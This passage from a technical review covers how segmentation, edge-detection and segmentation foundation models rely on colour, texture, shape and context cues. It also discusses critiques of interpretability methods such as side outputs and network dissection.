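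To isolate colour, the study restricted the network instead of the images. The network has only two or three 1 by 1 convolutions, so its receptive field is a single pixel. It can learn that blue pixels are often sky, but it can't learn patterns that span several pixels.

Isolating texture takes three steps:

1. The researchers use the correct labels to cut out all regions of one class, such as vegetation.
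2. They paste overlapping pieces of these regions together until they have a mosaic that shows only that class.
3. They scatter points over an empty image and assign each pixel to the nearest point, which divides the image into polygons called Voronoi cells. Each cell gets a random class and a piece of that class's mosaic.

The network learns to label the cells, whose outlines and positions carry no information about the class.

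To study shape, the researchers either converted photographs into edge maps with HED or applied edge-enhancing diffusion, which repeatedly spreads colour along edges but hardly across them. Diffusion turns a house's brickwork into an even patch, while the house keeps its outline and overall colour.

They applied this to Cityscapes, to 30,000 images from the driving simulator CARLA, and to PASCAL Context, a set of everyday photographs with 33 classes. The two architectures were DeepLabV3, a convolutional network, and SegFormer, a transformer of similar size. All networks started from random weights, so no cue could enter through pretraining. The mean IoU scores, in percent, were:

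| Cues in the training images | Cityscapes, DeepLabV3 | Cityscapes, SegFormer | CARLA, DeepLabV3 | PASCAL Context, DeepLabV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of one pixel (separate small network) | 11.3 | – | 15.6 | 4.9 |
| Shape, as edge maps | 13.4 | 11.3 | 11.4 | 4.7 |
| Texture, grey | 17.9 | 29.0 | 46.1 | 18.4 |
| Texture, colour | 20.1 | 31.9 | 56.5 | 17.8 |
| Shape by diffusion, grey | 27.9 | 39.0 | 37.1 | 25.8 |
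| Shape by diffusion, colour | 42.2 | 50.5 | 61.5 | 31.3 |
| All cues except colour | 64.2 | 64.5 | 75.7 | 45.4 |
| All cues | 65.2 | 66.4 | 75.7 | 45.5 |

Removing colour from the full photographs barely reduced performance. Shape and colour without texture still achieved a surprisingly large share of the full score on Cityscapes, about two thirds with DeepLabV3 and three quarters with SegFormer.

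Mütze and colleagues conclude that neither shape nor texture clearly dominates, but this depends on how they extract shape. In the table, the diffusion images gave better results than texture with the same colour information on both sets of real photographs. In the CARLA simulator, texture gave better results in grey and shape gave better results in colour. CARLA has only a few textures, so each is a good clue to the class. But the comparison favours shape because a smoothed photograph keeps the layout of the scene, with the road at the bottom and cars on it, while the mosaics have a random layout. Some of the advantage attributed to shape may therefore come from position and context.

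The low scores for edge maps are also misleading, because these networks learned from edge maps and then had to label photographs. When the researchers also converted the Cityscapes test photographs into edge maps, DeepLabV3 scored 55.8 instead of 13.4. The same change raised the colour diffusion network's score only from 42.2 to 48.5. Edge maps therefore hold much of the information needed for the task. But HED learned from outlines drawn by people, so its maps already reflect some judgement about what counts as an object.

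Shape mattered most near boundaries. Within four pixels of a boundary in Cityscapes, the network trained on shape and colour labelled 56.5% of pixels correctly, compared with 37.2% for the one trained on texture and colour. Inside regions, the figures were 88.6% and 75.1%. In CARLA, the texture network was more accurate inside regions (89.8% against 82.6%) but much less accurate near boundaries (47.9% against 70.4%). The texture network mainly recognised classes that cover large areas, such as road and vegetation, while the shape network was better at small objects such as people. The texture network's poor results near boundaries may partly be an artefact of the method, because it had trained only on straight-sided cells.

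SegFormer scored 8 to 12 points higher than DeepLabV3 on the texture and diffusion versions of Cityscapes, but the ranking of the cues was almost identical for the two architectures.

### Which cues a fully trained network uses

These experiments measure what a network can learn from a cue. A network trained on intact photographs may ignore a cue that it could have learned to use. To find out, Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues (2025), in *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition*, took 23 segmentation networks that had already been trained and tested them on altered images. The shape version of each image again came from edge-enhancing diffusion. For the texture version, they divided the photograph into 32 Voronoi cells and filled each cell with a random piece of the same photograph. Their shape-bias score is

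$$S = \frac{Q_S/s}{Q_S/s + Q_T/t}$$

where $Q_S$ and $Q_T$ are a network's mean IoU on the shape and texture versions, and *s* and *t* are the averages of these values over all the networks in the comparison. Some of the Cityscapes results, with mean IoU in percent, were:

| Network | Encoder | Intact | Shape version | Texture version | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabV3+ | Convolutional | 80.2 | 17.9 | 34.6 | 0.42 |
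| Mask2Former | Convolutional | 80.8 | 21.1 | 32.1 | 0.48 |
| Mask2Former | Transformer | 83.5 | 39.7 | 41.9 | 0.57 |
| SegFormer | Transformer | 81.9 | 39.2 | 40.0 | 0.58 |
| SETR | Transformer | 76.2 | 39.1 | 29.1 | 0.65 |

DeepLabV3+ scored 17.9 on smoothed photographs, while the much smaller DeepLabV3 that Mütze and colleagues trained on such photographs scored 48.5. The gap is large, although the networks and diffusion settings differ. A network can segment fairly well from shape and colour, but one trained on all cues can do badly without texture, perhaps partly because the images differ from those it was trained on.

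Heinert and colleagues conclude that transformers are more shape-biased than convolutional networks. This is consistent with the similar rankings that Mütze and colleagues found, because two architectures can learn similar amounts from each cue and still rely on different cues when all are available.

The score is relative, so a value of 0.5 means that the network's balance between the two versions is typical of the networks tested, not that it relies equally on shape and texture. SegFormer counts as shape-biased even though it scored slightly higher on the texture version. The texture version also keeps some shape, because a cell can be large enough to hold a whole pedestrian. In a photograph of 512 by 1024 pixels, it would cover about as much area as a 128-pixel square. On ADE20K, a varied collection of indoor and outdoor scenes, the difference between the convolutional and transformer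 versions of Mask2Former almost disappeared (0.515 and 0.502).

Training data also affects how much a network relies on texture. *Texture-Shape Bias Balancing for Robust Synthetic-to-Real Semantic Segmentation in Automotive NIR Imagery* (2026) used the same kind of score on near-infrared images and found that networks trained only on synthetic images relied more on texture than those trained on real ones. The strong texture results in CARLA suggest this may be because classes can be unusually easy to identify from rendered textures.

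### Removing objects from a scene

Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, tested context by removing one object at a time and measuring how the network's labels changed in the rest of the image, without using attribution maps. They cut out each object along its labelled outline, and a second network filled the hole with plausible background. They left out objects that covered more than 30% of the image because the filling looked poor.

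They tested UperNet, a convolutional network trained on ADE20K, and counted a class as affected if its IoU rose or fell by more than a set threshold. Removing a car affected the road in 21% of cases and the pavement in 22%. Removing a plant affected its pot in 50%, often because the network relabelled the pot as a rubbish bin. It is reasonable to use the plant as context for identifying the pot, but the network should recognise a road with or without cars.

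Most removals had little effect on most classes, which Shetty and colleagues take as evidence that flaws in the filling did not cause the changes. This is less convincing for roads, because the hole left by a car is usually filled with imitation road or pavement. They therefore also compared unedited photographs with and without cars, and trained a second UperNet on images with objects removed:

| IoU on unedited photographs | Road, with cars | Road, no cars | Pavement, with cars | Pavement, no cars |
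|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Training with objects removed | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.46 |

With the new training, removing an object affected the road in 9% of cases, down from 21%, and the pavement in 14%, down from 22%. But the training closed less than a third of the gap between photographs with and without cars. Scenes without cars probably differ in other ways, such as having unpaved roads or less distinct kerbs, so the improvement of 0.04 to 0.06 on these scenes is better evidence of dependence on cars than the whole gap is.

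### Shortcuts in medical images

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the answer in the training data but fails where people want to use the network. *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation* (Lin, Weng and colleagues, 2024) describes one in fetal ultrasound. Sonographers freeze an image, then add text and small measurement marks called calipers. A network trained on these images learned to use the marks, which are absent during a live scan.

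When the researchers digitally removed the marks from the test images, the Dice score fell from 0.77 to 0.71 for views of the head, from 0.76 to 0.72 for the cervix, and by less for the abdomen and femur. The editing could have caused some of this loss, so recordings of real examinations are a cleaner test. In 110 videos, Lin and colleagues compared the network's output on the same frozen image before and after the sonographer added the marks. For the head, the two outputs overlapped with a Dice score of 0.89, compared with 0.98 for a network trained on images without marks.

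Their second case involves position. Most lesions in ISIC 2017, a standard set of skin photographs, are near the centre. A U-Net trained on it labelled almost no pixels near the border as lesion, even when the researchers cropped the test photographs so that lesions reached the border. Training on randomly chosen quarters of the photographs fixed this. Lin and colleagues attribute the failure to the border signal from zero padding, but they did not train a network without padding. The U-Net may also have failed because it had rarely encountered a lesion cut off by the edge of a photograph.

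### Texture in Segment Anything

The Segment Anything Model (SAM), which Meta released in 2023, is a foundation model trained on more than a billion masks. A user marks a point or draws a box, and SAM outlines the object there without naming it. Zhang, Qiao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Segment Anything Model*, argue that it relies more on texture than on shape. They filled a bear-shaped region with one pattern, such as stripes, and its surroundings with another, such as a checkerboard, with no clear colour contrast between them. Then they blended in the outline of a cat. In most of their examples, SAM's mask followed the bear-shaped region rather than the cat's outline.

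Their evidence is a few pictures without scores. The two cues also differ in strength, since the pattern fills the whole image while the outline is only a thin line.

Cohen, Meivar and colleagues (2025), in *TextureSAM*, reach the opposite conclusion about SAM 2, the next version. In photographs where the correct regions are areas of uniform texture, SAM 2 split single regions into many pieces. They attribute this to a shape bias. They fine-tuned SAM 2 on ADE20K images in which they had replaced the objects' textures with random others. Mean IoU rose by about 0.20 on 256 natural photographs and 0.18 on synthetic images. In a later version, *Decoupling Shape and Texture in SAM-2 via Controlled Texture Replacement* (2026), the fine-tuned model nearly doubled SAM 2's score on some aerial, satellite and metallographic images.

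These results may be compatible. The first study suggests that SAM can separate two fine patterns, and the second that SAM 2 often fails to treat a coarser pattern as one region. A model that groups fine stripes but outlines each stone in a wall would produce both results. Fine-tuning also trained the model to output the regions the annotators wanted, so the improvement is not direct evidence of an earlier preference for shape.

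### Thin and low-contrast objects

Zhang, Konz and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying the Limits of Segmentation Foundation Models*, measured two properties that make objects hard to segment for SAM, SAM 2 and HQ-SAM, a variant designed for thin structures. One is the contour pixel rate, the share of an object's pixels that lie within four pixels of the background. It is about 0.15 for a solid square 100 pixels wide and 1 for a branch 8 pixels wide. On synthetic images of branching shapes, the rank correlation between this rate and IoU averaged −0.92. The correlation was weaker on real images but mostly still clear.

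The other property is how easily a simple classifier can tell the object's texture from that of its immediate surroundings. This separability had an average rank correlation of 0.65 with IoU on real images. In a controlled test with 484 objects, SAM's accuracy fell when style transfer made each object's texture more like its background. Objects with distorted shapes were easier for SAM than intact ones, perhaps because the distortion added contrast. These results support the view that SAM relies heavily on local differences in appearance.

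Thin objects get lower IoU scores partly because a one-pixel shift affects a larger share of their area. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the scores of networks trained from scratch on the same kinds of images did not decline as sharply as SAM's. The researchers suggest that SAM mistakes dense branches for a texture and fills in the gaps between them. They call the limitation fundamental because it persisted after fine-tuning, even on the examples used to fine-tune the model. That conclusion is too strong, since they fine-tuned only the mask decoder and left the image encoder frozen.

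### SAM 3 and its successors

Meta's *SAM 3* (2025) can take a short noun phrase and outline every matching object. Low contrast still seems to cause errors. In an orchard test, *Generalization vs. Specialization* (2025), SAM 3 missed 1,393 apples, especially those that were hidden or blended into the background. But three detectors fine-tuned on apples missed between 1,237 and 1,537, so many of these apples were hard to find. *Adapting Segment Anything Model 3 for Concept-Driven Lesion Segmentation in Medical Images* (2026) found that when medical lesions were marked with a box, SAM 3 performed similarly to SAM 2 in most examples and better in some difficult ones.

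Some of SAM 3's failures happen after it has located the object. *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects* (Wu, Liu and Zhen, 2026) traced them to the presence score, the model's estimate of how likely the requested concept is to appear anywhere in the image. SAM 3 multiplies each detection's own score by the presence score and discards results below 0.5. It therefore discards a detection that scores 0.9 if the presence score is 0.1, because the product is 0.09.

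When prompted with "camouflaged object", SAM 3 returned a detection on only 2% of the images in COD10K, a dataset of camouflaged objects, and its output had an IoU of 0.010. When Wu and colleagues set the presence score to 1 and changed nothing else, the IoU rose to 0.469. Detection also depended heavily on wording. SAM 3 returned a detection for "glass" on 93% of images of transparent objects but for "see-through object" on 1%, although its internal maps were nearly as accurate for the second phrase (0.840 against 0.878). SAM 3.1 showed almost the same pattern. A missing mask is therefore weak evidence that these models cannot distinguish an object from its background.

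None of these studies repeats the tests with conflicting patterns or branching shapes on SAM 3, so it is unclear whether the earlier results hold for it. *From Pixels to Concepts* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has the closest test of conflicting cues, with 2,146 examples edited while keeping the object's outline fixed. A suitcase got a giraffe pattern, a teddy bear got a snowy background, and an airplane became a cloud of the same shape. The models tested, including SAM 3, often accurately outlined the object even when the phrase was wrong. SAM 3 confidently outlined the teddy bear when prompted with "polar bear".

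Surface, surroundings and shape can all mislead these models, but the test does not show which cue is strongest because each phrase is tested separately. A model can match both "teddy bear" and "polar bear" to the same object, whereas the classifier in the cat-and-elephant test could output only one label.

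## What edge-detection networks detect

The word "edge" can mean a sharp change in brightness or colour, the boundary of an object, or a line that a person chose to draw. In *A Brief Analysis of the Holistically-Nested Edge Detector*, Grompone von Gioi and Randall (2022) illustrate this ambiguity with a zebra's stripes and ask whether a person's clothes count as separate objects.

The Canny detector responds only to changes in brightness. It blurs the image slightly, computes how steeply brightness changes at each pixel, and then applies non-maximum suppression, which keeps a pixel only if its steepness is the largest along the direction of the change. If the steepness across a border is 2, 6, 9, 5 and 1, only the pixel with 9 is kept, so the line is one pixel wide. Wibisono and Hang (2020) write in *FINED* that the main shortcoming of such methods is that they cannot recognise and exclude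 texture.

Networks trained on BSDS500 learn from boundaries drawn by people, who mostly outline objects and skip texture. A network that reproduces these boundaries well might recognise objects, or it might have learned which brightness changes people tend to draw.

### Five edge maps in one network

HED makes its five edge predictions with side outputs, one at the end of each VGG16 stage. A side output is a 1 by 1 convolution that turns all the units at one position (64 in the first stage, 512 in the last) into a single edge score. After upsampling, a final convolution fuses the five maps:

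$$\hat{y}_j = \sigma\Big(\sum_{m=1}^{5} h_m\, a^{(m)}_j\Big)$$

Here $a^{(m)}_j$ is the score from side output *m* at pixel *j*, and $h_m$ is a learned weight that is the same for every pixel. The function σ converts the sum to a value between 0 and 1.

Training compares the fused map with the human drawings, and also compares each side output with them separately. This second part is called deep supervision. The loss for side output *m* is

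$$\ell^{(m)} = -\beta \sum_{j \in \text{edge}} \log p^{(m)}_j \;-\; (1-\beta) \sum_{j \in \text{non-edge}} \log\big(1 - p^{(m)}_j\big)$$

where $p^{(m)}_j$ is the predicted probability of an edge and β is the share of non-edge pixels. About 90% of pixels are not edges, so an edge pixel gets nine times the weight of a non-edge pixel. Without this correction, a network could achieve a low loss by predicting almost no edges.

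*Holistically-Nested Edge Detection* lists scores on BSDS500 for each side output and for several combinations. Average precision summarises precision and recall over all thresholds.

| Edge map | ODS | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Side output 1 | 0.595 | 0.582 |
| Side output 2 | 0.697 | 0.673 |
| Side output 3 | 0.738 | 0.717 |
| Side output 4 | 0.740 | 0.672 |
| Side output 5 | 0.606 | 0.429 |
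| Average of 1 to 4 | 0.760 | 0.800 |
| Average of 1 to 5 | 0.774 | 0.822 |
| Learned fusion | 0.782 | 0.787 |

The paper reports the same scores for side outputs 2 and 3 as for two FCN variants, so one of the pairs may be a copying mistake.

The first side output scores low, as expected from its tiny receptive field. Deeper outputs produce coarser, more global maps that keep the main object boundaries. The fifth also scores low, probably because it has only one cell for every 16 pixels in each direction. Yet adding it to the average of the other four raised ODS from 0.760 to 0.774, so it contains information that they lack.

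Deep supervision makes these maps much easier to read than ordinary hidden layers, with little effect on accuracy. If the loss applied only to the fused map, only the weighted sum of the side outputs would matter. With equal weights, side scores of 5 and −3 give the same total as 1 and 1, so an individual side output would not have to look like an edge map. When the researchers trained HED without deep supervision, the first two side outputs showed no clear order and many boundaries were missing from the deeper ones. The fused map's ODS fell only from 0.782 to 0.771. After retraining with more varied image sizes, the gap was smaller, at 0.790 with deep supervision and 0.785 without.

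A side output resembles a probe, but the encoder adapts to it during training and the network computes its final answer from it. As in the FCN, a researcher can split each pixel's score exactly into contributions from each network depth. Grompone von Gioi and Randall point out that the fused score, before σ, is a weighted combination of 1,472 features. The side outputs do not show what those features are, since each one compresses dozens or hundreds of units into a single number. Training also requires the side outputs to look like edge maps, so their appearance is little evidence of how the encoder computes them.

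Supervising a side output doesn't guarantee a useful map either. Grompone von Gioi and Randall (2022), in *A Brief Analysis of the Dense Extreme Inception Network for Edge Detection*, examined DexiNed, a later network with six side outputs. Its developers released two sets of trained weights, and in one of them the fifth side output is zero for every image. The fused map is still good, so the final output doesn't reveal the fault.

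### Stripes, shadows and missing contours

Grompone von Gioi and Randall ran HED on a handful of images and judged the results by eye. It found the outline of a leaf against a background of nearly the same green, although that photograph was in its training set. It also did well on a greyscale photograph of a mannequin from a different source, missing only some details such as a long, thin structure behind the head. With moderate noise, it missed some fine edges and detected false ones in the background.

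HED does not distinguish edges from ridges, which are thin structures such as a dragonfly's leg. Where the dragonfly's wing approaches its abdomen, the two detected edges gradually merge into one line. HED usually draws lines about five pixels wide, however sharp the edge in the photograph.

The most informative test used a Siemens star, a pattern of black and white wedges that narrow towards the centre. HED marked the borders between wedges near the rim but stopped where the wedges were about 10 pixels wide. The borders it missed have the highest possible contrast, and its first stage works at full resolution, so the architecture does not prevent HED from detecting them. Grompone von Gioi and Randall suggest that HED learned to omit them because annotators do not draw the fine patterns inside textures. If so, HED applied this drawing convention to a picture with no texture in the ordinary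 sense.

HED also responded more weakly to some orientations than to others. When the researchers rotated the star by 90 degrees, the weak directions stayed fixed relative to the frame, so the weakness comes from the network rather than the picture. This is surprising because the training set contained each photograph at 16 angles. The researchers conclude that HED learned a mixture of semantic and geometrical analysis, probably dominated by geometry, and they doubt that 300 training photographs are enough to teach it how people decide what counts as an object.

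DexiNed's developers trained it on their own dataset, BIPED, in which computer-vision experts marked edges in the image instead of object boundaries. This makes the labels less ambiguous, but the experts still drew different lines on the same car and the same windows in two photographs of a street taken from slightly different viewpoints. DexiNed is similarly inconsistent, detecting some coloured stripes in a photograph but missing others that look nearly identical.

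In one photograph from the DexiNed analysis, people see a contour in places where the brightness does not change, such as where a man's legs meet a table. DexiNed marked no edges there, so in this picture it responded to changes in the image and did not fill in the outlines of objects. A similar test of HED would be worthwhile, because HED learned from drawings of object boundaries.

### Texture in the feature maps

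Wibisono and Hang examined the filters and feature maps of FINED, a small three-stage edge detector, to find out how it identifies edge pixels. Many of the 48 small filters in its first layer resemble detectors for lines and ramps in various directions. Some of that layer's 16 feature maps look like edge maps, while others look more like segmentations, with whole regions bright or dark. By the third stage, most of the displayed maps show object edges, and texture edges have faded.

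Wibisono and Hang suggest that because people rarely draw texture, the network learns to detect objects in order to suppress the edges inside them. The first layer cannot detect objects, because each of its units covers only 3 by 3 pixels. A map there that resembles a segmentation is more likely to reflect the colour or brightness of a region. The fading of texture by the third stage is more interesting, but the evidence is 16 maps, chosen at random from 256 and judged by eye. The maps at that stage also have only a quarter of the original height and width, so pooling may have removed some of the fine texture. Wibisono and Hang did not switch off any units to see whether texture edges returned.

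A filter that looks like an edge detector may also be a poor one. In *Revisiting Edge Detection in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Le and Kayal (2020) generated small patches with an edge between two random colours, along with patches of random noise, and tested whether single units could tell them apart. A single unit in the first layer generally cannot. Suppose it subtracts the left half of the patch from the right half. An edge can give +0.5 or −0.5, depending on which side is brighter, while noise gives values near 0, so no single threshold separates both kinds of edge from the noise. A small network with three hidden units did so with 99.9% accuracy, because different units can handle different directions of change.

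Le and Kayal then tested units in a trained VGG-16 image classifier, choosing thresholds that gave each unit its best possible score. The best units in the first layer reached about 56% accuracy, barely above chance, and those in the second reached 60 to 63%. The best in the third layer reached 87 to 98%, depending on the angle of the edge. HED starts from VGG-16 weights, but further training changes them. Its first side output also combines all 64 units of the second layer, so it can detect edges even if no single unit in that layer is a good edge detector.

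### Why the lines are thick

Edge networks usually draw thick lines, which researchers thin with non-maximum suppression before scoring them. Earlier work mostly blamed the class-balanced loss. Ye, Yi and colleagues (2023), in *Delving into Crispness*, instead blame the human labels, which often lie a few pixels away from the true edge. They measure thickness with

$$\text{crispness} = \frac{\text{sum of the edge map after non-maximum suppression}}{\text{sum of the edge map before it}}$$

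A map with lines one pixel wide has a crispness close to 1. If the values across a line are 0.3, 0.6, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, only the 0.9 remains, so the crispness is 0.9/2.7, or 0.33.

A simple calculation shows how both the labels and the loss can thicken a line. Suppose that people draw a certain kind of border in exactly the right place 60% of the time, one pixel to the left 20% of the time and one pixel to the right 20% of the time. The photograph does not reveal which will happen. With ordinary cross-entropy, the network minimises its loss by predicting 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, a three-pixel line with a crispness of 0.6. With the class-balanced loss, the best prediction for a pixel that people mark with probability *p* is

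$$q = \frac{\beta p}{\beta p + (1-\beta)(1-p)}$$

For β = 0.9 the three values become 0.69, 0.93 and 0.69, and crispness falls to 0.40. A thick line can therefore be the correct output for a network trained to predict where people might draw edges.

To test the effect of the labels, Ye and colleagues trained a network called PiDiNet on labels from the Canny detector, which lie exactly on the brightness changes. They then distorted those labels with random local shifts of increasing strength, averaged several distorted versions to imitate several annotators, and retrained the network on each set, using the same loss throughout. Crispness fell from 0.468 with undistorted labels to 0.278 with the strongest distortion, close to the result with human labels. When they mixed distorted and undistorted labels, crispness mostly stayed low until more than 90% of the labels were undistorted.

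They also corrected the human labels. Their method runs the Canny detector at a very low threshold so that it finds too many edges, keeps those that coincide with the human lines, and uses a second network to fill the gaps. The results for PiDiNet on BSDS500 were:

| Training labels | Loss | Average crispness |
|---|---|---|
| Human | Class-balanced | 0.250 |
| Human | Dice | 0.306 |
| Corrected | Class-balanced | 0.424 |
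| Corrected | Dice | 0.546 |
| Canny, undistorted | Class-balanced | 0.468 |

Correcting the labels helped more than switching to a loss based on the overlap between prediction and label, and doing both helped most. With the corrected labels, ODS measured after thinning fell slightly, from 0.780 to 0.771. The test labels contain the same kinds of placement errors as the training labels, so more accurately placed lines can score lower.

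The experiment with distorted labels is convincing because only the distortion changed. But even perfectly placed labels gave a crispness of only 0.468, less than half the maximum, so misalignment cannot be the whole explanation. Çetinkaya, Kalkan and Akbaş (2026) name three causes in *MatchED*. The first is misplaced labels, and the second is merging the drawings of several annotators, who disagree about which boundaries to include and where they lie. The third is the photograph itself, in which optical blur and lighting spread most borders over several pixels. They argue for these causes but do not test them separately.

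MatchED is a small module that turns a detector's thick edge map into a thin one. During training, it pairs each predicted edge pixel with at most one labelled pixel nearby (less than 4 pixels away on BSDS500), favouring close pairs and confident predictions. It then moves the label to the matched prediction, so training does not penalise a line for being slightly away from the human one. Adding MatchED to PiDiNet raised crispness on BSDS500 from 0.202 to about 0.92. The combination scored an ODS of 0.800 without any thinning, compared with 0.789 for ordinary PiDiNet after thinning.

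This shows that a network can learn to draw thin lines from the usual human labels if training tolerates small shifts. It doesn't show which of the three causes matters most, because the matching could compensate for all of them. Çetinkaya and colleagues also report that the detector's own output stays as thick as before, so the module works more like a learned thinning step than a fix for the detector.

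*MEMO* (2026) further complicates the argument about labels because it produces crisp edges using only cross-entropy, by changing training and how the network makes predictions. It first trains on a large synthetic dataset, whose labels may be better aligned than human ones. But it also fills in the edge map over several steps, so once it has placed an edge at one pixel, it can leave the neighbouring pixels empty. An ordinary detector cannot do this because it outputs all its probabilities at once. Uncertain labels may explain the network's uncertainty about a line's position, but how it makes predictions determines whether that uncertainty appears as a thick line.

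### A network with a visual illusion

In the tilt illusion, a circle of parallel stripes sits inside a larger field of stripes. People see the inner stripes as tilted slightly away from the outer ones when the two sets differ by about 30 degrees, and slightly towards them when the difference is about 60 degrees. In *Recurrent Neural Circuits for Contour Detection*, Linsley, Kim and colleagues (2020) asked whether the illusion is a defect of human vision or a side effect of computations that help people find contours.

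γ-Net adds recurrent connections to VGG16, based on a model of the visual cortex. Over eight steps, units suppress or strengthen the responses of other units in the same layer, and deeper layers influence shallower ones. With full training on BSDS500, γ-Net had an ODS of 0.802, against 0.806 for BDCN, a leading feed-forward network, and 0.803 for people. Without augmented data, γ-Net trained on 10% of the images did about as well as BDCN trained on all of them. In a photograph of zebras, γ-Net first marks the stripes, then gradually suppresses them over the eight steps in favour of the animals' outlines.

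To test for the illusion, the researchers froze both networks and trained a small decoder on each one's output to estimate the orientation of stripes. The decoders were trained on 100,000 images that each had stripes of a single orientation, and both became nearly perfect. The researchers then showed the networks 1,000 images in which the inner and outer stripes had different orientations. The estimates from γ-Net's output shifted in the same pattern as human judgements, while those from BDCN's did not. Simply mixing the inner and outer stripes would have produced the opposite pattern.

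They then trained γ-Net further to report the true orientation of the inner stripes, keeping the decoder fixed so that γ-Net itself had to change. They trained a control copy the same way, but on images with a single orientation, which cause no illusion. On the 200 BSDS500 test photographs, the corrected network detected contours less accurately than the control (*t*(199) = 13.57, *p* < 0.001). This *t*-value implies that the average loss was about 0.96 standard deviations of the per-image differences in accuracy, so the corrected network probably did worse on most photographs. In the examples shown, it marked more low-level edges, while the control kept to object boundaries.

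This experiment is the closest thing in the edge-detection literature to an intervention on a network's internal computation, but its control is weaker than it seems. The original network was already nearly perfect at the control task, so its weights probably needed little change. Correcting the illusion may have changed many more weights, including some unrelated to the illusion. A better control would be another orientation task on which the network initially made similarly large errors.

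The link between the illusion and accuracy is also specific to this kind of network. BDCN detected contours just as well without showing the illusion. A version of γ-Net with only broad connections within layers showed the whole illusion but detected contours less well than the full network.

### Edges, objects or drawing habits

The Multicue dataset allows a direct comparison of two definitions of an edge. Each of its 100 scenes has six drawings of edges and five of object boundaries. In results collected by Çetinkaya and colleagues, PiDiNet had an ODS of 0.855 on the edge labels and 0.818 on the boundary labels, while people scored 0.750 and 0.760. The same architecture can therefore learn either definition from photographs of the same scenes, depending on the labels.

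Scores above the human level are easier to understand if the network learns a consensus. A network trained on many people's drawings can estimate which lines most people would include, whereas one person's drawing contains individual choices. Grompone von Gioi and Randall make this point about HED, but it is unclear exactly what consensus HED learned. According to the HED paper, a pixel counted as an edge only if at least three annotators had marked it, because weaker edges disrupted the training of the deeper side outputs. When Grompone von Gioi and Randall inspected the released training labels, they found what seemed to be the sum of all the drawings, including lines that only one person had drawn. The threshold may have been applied later, during training.

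There is less evidence that these networks recognise objects. γ-Net suppresses zebra stripes, which suggests that it uses more than local contrast, but it could do this by grouping similar stripes into one texture, without recognising an animal. FINED reached an ODS of 0.788, the same as a retrained HED, with about a fourteenth of the weights. Its starting weights came from a smaller edge detector, not an image classifier, so this level of accuracy does not seem to require features learned for naming objects. The comparison is imperfect because FINED had extra training photographs and averaged its predictions over three image sizes. The best current explanation is that edge networks detect changes in brightness and colour and select the ones annotators tend to mark, using surrounding texture and, to an unknown extent, object shape.

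There is very little mechanistic work on these networks. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to switch off units in a trained edge detector, or edit its features, to learn how it separates outlines from texture. Recent papers such as *MatchED* and *MEMO* aim for thinner and more accurate lines. Researchers have found boundary features in DINOv2, but it is a general-purpose encoder, not an edge detector. HED would be a convenient place to start, because its final score is a simple combination of 1,472 features. A researcher could remove each feature's contribution in turn and measure whether texture edges, object boundaries or both change.

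## Single units, linear probes and networks built to be readable

Researchers have looked inside segmentation and depth networks more often than inside edge detectors. The simplest method checks which labelled regions each individual unit responds to.

### Naming a unit by overlap

*Network Dissection* (2017) introduced this method for image classifiers. It scores every unit as if the unit were a small segmentation network. The test images come from Broden, a collection in which people have labelled colours, textures, materials, object parts and objects. With the settings in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022), the procedure is:

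1. Run every image through the network and record the unit's activation map.
2. Find the value that only 0.5% of the unit's activations exceed.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of its image and mark the pixels above that value.
4. Compare the marked pixels with the labels for each concept, and name the unit after a concept if the IoU exceeds 0.04.

The IoU pools the pixels of all images, so each pair of unit and concept gets a single score.

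The 0.5% rule makes high scores impossible for common concepts, so a threshold of 0.04 is stricter than it looks. Suppose the dataset has 100,000 pixels, so the unit marks 500. If wheels cover 2,000 pixels and 400 of the marked pixels lie on wheels, the IoU is 400/2,100, or 0.19. Even if every marked pixel were on a wheel, the IoU would be only 0.25. If road covers 33,000 pixels, a unit that marks only road scores 500/33,000, or 0.015. This is below the threshold, so the procedure would not label the unit, even though every pixel it marks is road.

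*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises the results for classifiers. Even the best example units reached an IoU of only 0.30, few units passed 0.04, and only about a quarter of the concepts matched any unit. The cap explains some of this. The paper's more serious objection is that overlap does not show whether removing the unit would make the network lose the concept. A unit can also score poorly because it responds consistently to something nobody labelled.

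Natekar, Kori and Krishnamurthi (2019), in *Demystifying Brain Tumor Segmentation Networks*, applied the method to three networks trained on MRI scans. Two were U-Nets with different encoders, and the third was an encoder-decoder without skip or residual connections. The networks' Dice scores for the whole tumour were 0.83, 0.79 and 0.74. All three had units whose marked pixels matched a labelled region, such as the whole tumour or the oedema (swelling) around it. One unit in a U-Net seemed to mark the brain's white and grey matter, which had no labels in training.

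A network trained to outline tumours can be expected to have units that outline tumours, especially near its output. The white and grey matter unit is more interesting, but without labels the researchers had to judge it by eye. Their processing may also have made units look more specialised than they are. They marked the top 1% of activations because this gave the best-looking masks and the best Dice scores, then kept only the largest connected region in each mask. A unit that responded to the tumour and, more weakly, to a spot on the other side of the brain would therefore appear to detect only the tumour. The researchers did not switch off any units in the dissection.

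### Units that respond to one distance

Depth has no object classes to name units after, but it does have distances. You, Tsai and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Networks for Monocular Depth Estimation*, divided the depth range into 64 bins, which get wider with distance, and calculated each unit's average activation over all pixels in each bin. They defined a unit's depth selectivity as

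$$DS_k = \frac{|R_k^{\max}| - |\bar R_k^{\text{rest}}|}{|R_k^{\max}| + |\bar R_k^{\text{rest}}|}$$

where $|R_k^{\max}|$ is the size of the unit's largest average response and $|\bar R_k^{\text{rest}}|$ is the mean size of its responses in the other bins. With four bins and responses of 0.2, 1.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the largest is 1.5 and the others average 0.2, so the selectivity is 1.3/1.7, or 0.76. A unit that responds equally to all distances scores 0, and one that responds to a single bin scores 1.

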